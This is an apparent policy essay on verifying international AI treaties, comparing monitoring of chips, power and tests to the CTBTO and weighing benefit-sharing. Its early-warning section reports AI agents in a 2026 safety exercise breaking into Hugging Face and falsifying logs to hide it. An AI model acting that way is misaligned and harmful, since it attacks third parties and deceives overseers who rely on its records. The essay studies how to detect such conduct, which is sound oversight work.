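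Earlier work drew mainly on older treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because it had no inspections and a secret Soviet programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. Proposals from 2025 go into more detail about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would first exclude computers too weak for a large training run and check the rest. It uses the size of a run as a proxy for danger because nobody understands the dangers well enough to ban them directly.

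*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds identity checks on cloud customers, tracking of important components, chips that report their own use, and audits of data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and would require parties to accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters. A technical body would measure power, heat and network traffic there and rerun some of the declared work to check the declarations.

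Recent proposals by companies and governments would require other records. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). To enforce such limits, a verifier would have to test the models. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors until 14 days after training it (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Checking that promise would require records of how the company's staff use unreleased models.

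| Record | Who supplies it | Could the body check it independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports and locations | Customs agencies, chip makers, data centres | Partly, by counting chips on site |
| Electricity, heat and network traffic | Grid companies and data centres | Yes, with its own instruments |
| Declared training runs | Developers | Partly, by rerunning samples |
| Identities of cloud customers | Cloud companies | Only by auditing them |
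| Test results | Developers and outside evaluators | Yes, if it can run the model |
| Incident reports | Developers and victims | Only by investigating |

### Proposals that draw on the CTBTO or on benefits

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) offer the plan closest to the CTBTO in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that standing institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. They therefore propose a new organization whose first layer is continuous monitoring, as at the CTBTO, and whose institutions are modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons body. It would monitor power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and companies could volunteer data from their machines. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong.

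Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside the question of whether states would accept such a treaty. Their plan borrows the CTBTO's technical design but offers members none of the civil benefits meant to win the CTBTO support. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the IMS for another reason, as an example of countries developing verification tools together. It also mentions a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with an earlier treaty.

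Proposals that rely on benefits are usually modelled on other institutions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises four types from earlier work: a scientific assessment body, a monitoring organization, a joint research laboratory and an access initiative. Its examples of an access initiative are Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), suggests that sharing AI resources could attract states that are not at the forefront of the technology. It also describes a proposal by Trager and others to use trade as an incentive.

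### Talks between governments in late 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than any of these plans would require. After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

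On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these announcements creates an inspectorate.

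*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to go further. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would require developers to report incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage risks, and direct AI towards public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The compact is still only a British proposal.

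### Early warning of cyberattacks and escaped agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The attack is a good case for judging what an early warning service could have done.

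A body that waited for companies' reports would probably have learned of the attack only after it was over, and records of chip use would probably not have revealed it sooner. On the generous assumption that each of the 700 agents used a whole eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts, together they would have needed 7 megawatts, or about 2 per cent of the power of a 300-megawatt data centre. They would also have used about the same amount of power if they had been doing harmless work.

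Network measurements would have had a better chance. If OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, an instrument on their outgoing connections might have detected traffic that should not have existed. The body would need to know which machines are supposed to be isolated, because ordinary data centres constantly exchange data with customers.

The body could have been most useful after the attack, by comparing the victim's report with developers' records. If Hugging Face had sent it the attackers' network addresses and methods, the body could have asked every large developer to search for them the same day. A developer whose agents were responsible could then have found matches in its records. Meanwhile, other companies could have checked their systems for the same intruders. But the agents tried to falsify logs, so relying on one company's records would be risky.

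Hospitals, government departments and small companies without their own security teams would gain most from such warnings. They already get some warnings from national agencies, but those agencies cannot require foreign developers to search their records. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, IBTimes UK reported. The US-China channel might cover the most serious cases. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

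A detailed warning may also reveal a weakness that other victims have not yet repaired, so the body would have to tell the affected companies first and publish the attack method later. Withholding warnings from states that had not joined would make little sense, because attackers could use infected computers there to attack members. Since non-members would receive the warnings too, states would have little reason to join to get them, as with tsunami warnings.

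### Research access to incident and test data

The body would hold incident reports and test results for its own work, but others could use them too. A university team could study which safeguards fail most often, and a small developer could learn from a larger one's mistakes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers sharing among national AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test models. It argues that common methods would spare companies conflicting national demands and give them less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards.

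These institutes already supply some of this information, and developers publish test results for their own models. The new body could add results that can be compared across all large developers, as well as reports that companies would prefer to keep private. Those reports would be especially valuable because a company's public account of its own failure may leave out the most embarrassing details.

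Publishing the test itself could ruin it, however. Perplexity shows the problem clearly:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces of text in the test and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one eighth would score 8, and a better predictor would score lower. To compare models fairly, the body needs text that none of them has seen in training. If it published the text, a developer could train on it and get a misleadingly low score, though a developer trying to stay under a capability limit would instead want a high score. The body could release a test only after replacing it. The CTBTO does not have this problem, because publishing a recording of an earthquake does not affect the next one.

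Records of attacks would be even riskier to share. The CTBTO's vDEC contract forbids researchers to pass on recordings. If a researcher broke a similar contract covering attack records, they could release a working method of attack, which is far more dangerous than a recording of whale songs. The body could more safely let researchers run their analysis on its computers and receive only summary results, or publish incident reports with names and technical details removed. Neither approach would let other researchers fully check the results, which is already a weakness of vDEC.

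### Statistics on computing and electricity

A body that tracked chips and measured data centres' power use could publish totals for each country. Grid planners could use them to decide where to build power lines, and economists could follow investment in AI. Residents near data centres might also want the figures. KJZZ reported that voters in both parties opposed unlimited construction in the 2026 US midterm elections. Communities have also complained of noise and pollution.

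The International Energy Agency already publishes estimates of data centres' electricity use, and grid companies know how much each large customer draws. The new body would add measurements where others have only estimates, particularly in countries that publish little. These measurements are the easiest benefit to provide because total electricity use can be useful to know without showing what anyone used the chips for.

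Frequent figures for individual sites would reveal much more. An analyst who knew the electricity use of a cluster could estimate the number of calculations in a training run from

operations = (P / w) × r × u × t

where P is the power of the site, w the power needed per chip, r the chip's top speed, u the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and t the length of the run. Suppose that a site draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that it achieves 35 per cent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The site then has about 71,000 chips and performs about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival would learn the approximate size of the run, and when it started and stopped, from the electricity data alone.

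Even national totals can reveal a company's figures when there are few companies. If three operators use 500, 300 and 30 megawatts, the published total is 830. The second-largest operator can subtract its own 300 and conclude the largest uses at most 530, which is only 6 per cent too high. Statistics offices have rules for withholding such totals, and the monitoring body could apply them or publish only regional figures, but countries with one or two large operators would then get the least detail.

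### Help for states without their own evaluators

Many governments have nobody who can test an advanced model. ICT4Peace (2026) counts 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that are party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Some of these countries may have capable experts, but many would need help to judge whether a model was safe to use in their hospitals or power stations.

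The body would need evaluators and test tools for its own inspections, and it could lend them to members for less than each country would spend building its own institute. Pay is the main expense. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A team of ten at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year in salaries. The US government's AI evaluation centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At the same pay, a shared team of 40 would cost $20 million a year, or about $170,000 for each of the 118 countries if they split it equally.

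Britain may supply some of this help itself. It plans to share its institute's expertise with other countries, according to Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But a country that buys a British company's model might prefer an evaluator that does not work for the British government.

Help with testing AI models is the most promising of the four benefits as a reason to join, because the body could reserve it for members without endangering anyone. The CTBTO's training and software for national data centres are the nearest equivalent. The help would still need limits, because evaluators learn to draw dangerous skills out of a model, and a government could use that training to develop cyberattacks. The body could reduce that risk by running the most sensitive tests itself and giving the government only the results.

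### Natural signals and company secrets

IMS stations record vibrations and sound and sample air, none of which anybody owns, although the host state controls the instruments. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating solar geoengineering, describes the network as shared technical infrastructure rather than an audit of national accounts. An AI monitoring body would be much closer to an audit because, although it could measure power and heat itself, most of its information would describe what companies and governments were doing with their computers.

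The civil benefits of a monitoring system depend partly on what it collects incidentally. The IMS is designed to detect explosions, but it also records earthquakes, whales and volcanoes, which scientists want to study and no government needs to hide. An AI monitoring body looking for banned training runs would also collect data on lawful ones, including companies' research plans, their customers' business and perhaps military work.

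Good verification would also leave less to share. If inspectors rerun n randomly chosen tasks and a fraction f of the declarations are false, the chance that they find at least one false declaration is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of declarations were false, 60 reruns would find at least one about 95 per cent of the time. A sealed computer could do the reruns and tell inspectors only whether each result matched. Those 60 yes-or-no answers would be enough to check the treaty but of no use to a researcher. Companies and states would probably insist on a design like this. War on the Rocks notes that inspections in the test-ban negotiations of the 1960s offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage, and that the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

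The body could not rely on its hosts to keep every instrument running. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing data to trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. Given the 2019 gap in Russian radionuclide data, missing data should also count as an anomaly. Otherwise an operator could avoid inspection by disconnecting the meter.

### Benefits as a reason to join, and the risks

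Advocates of benefit sharing argue that most countries will never train a frontier model, so a treaty that only restricts training offers them little directly. Their cooperation is still valuable because they could host data centres or let restricted chips pass through their ports. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites work by Dennis and others suggesting that benefit sharing could also appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

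Countries also disagree about what an international body is for. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts agreements that tie AI to human rights and democracy, such as the OECD's principles, with Chinese initiatives that emphasise sovereignty, development and wider access. A body that offered only inspections might attract few of the countries drawn to the second approach. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes relying on reputation instead, with regular assessments of each country's participation to make leaving embarrassing. Countries would give up less this way than by sharing technology, but a government that expects a strategic advantage from leaving can probably tolerate the embarrassment.

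The most attractive benefits are also the most dangerous to share. Warnings and national statistics are fairly safe, but non-members would get much of their value without joining. Chips, computing time and access to advanced models are easy to reserve for members, but a government could use all three to build the systems that the treaty was meant to limit. The US government already treats them as strategic goods, and on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

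Even generous civil benefits would do little to persuade the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, to join an AI monitoring body, because they have their own chips, models and testers. The test ban's civil benefits had the same weakness with the states whose ratifications it still needs. The two countries would be more likely to join to get information about each other, provided that the body could protect their secrets.

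Critics of benefit sharing also worry that it would weaken inspections, since officials who run a popular access programme may hesitate to accuse one of its recipients. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and inspects it, but its record does not clearly support this fear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the agency with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering Iran's undeclared facilities in the early 2000s. However, an exile group had publicly named two of the Iranian sites before inspectors visited them, which weakens that example.

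Separate institutions could reduce the conflict. ICT4Peace proposes binding rules only for extreme risks that cross borders and would leave other rules to individual countries, much as governments adopted common standards only for the most important banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A different organization could then handle access to AI, as in the model based on Gavi. States might join the access body and ignore the inspectors, so advocates who want benefits to encourage compliance would have to make inspection a condition of access. The inspectors would still not have to run a popular programme, but a member could lose its chips if they found against it, which would give its government a strong reason to dispute the evidence.
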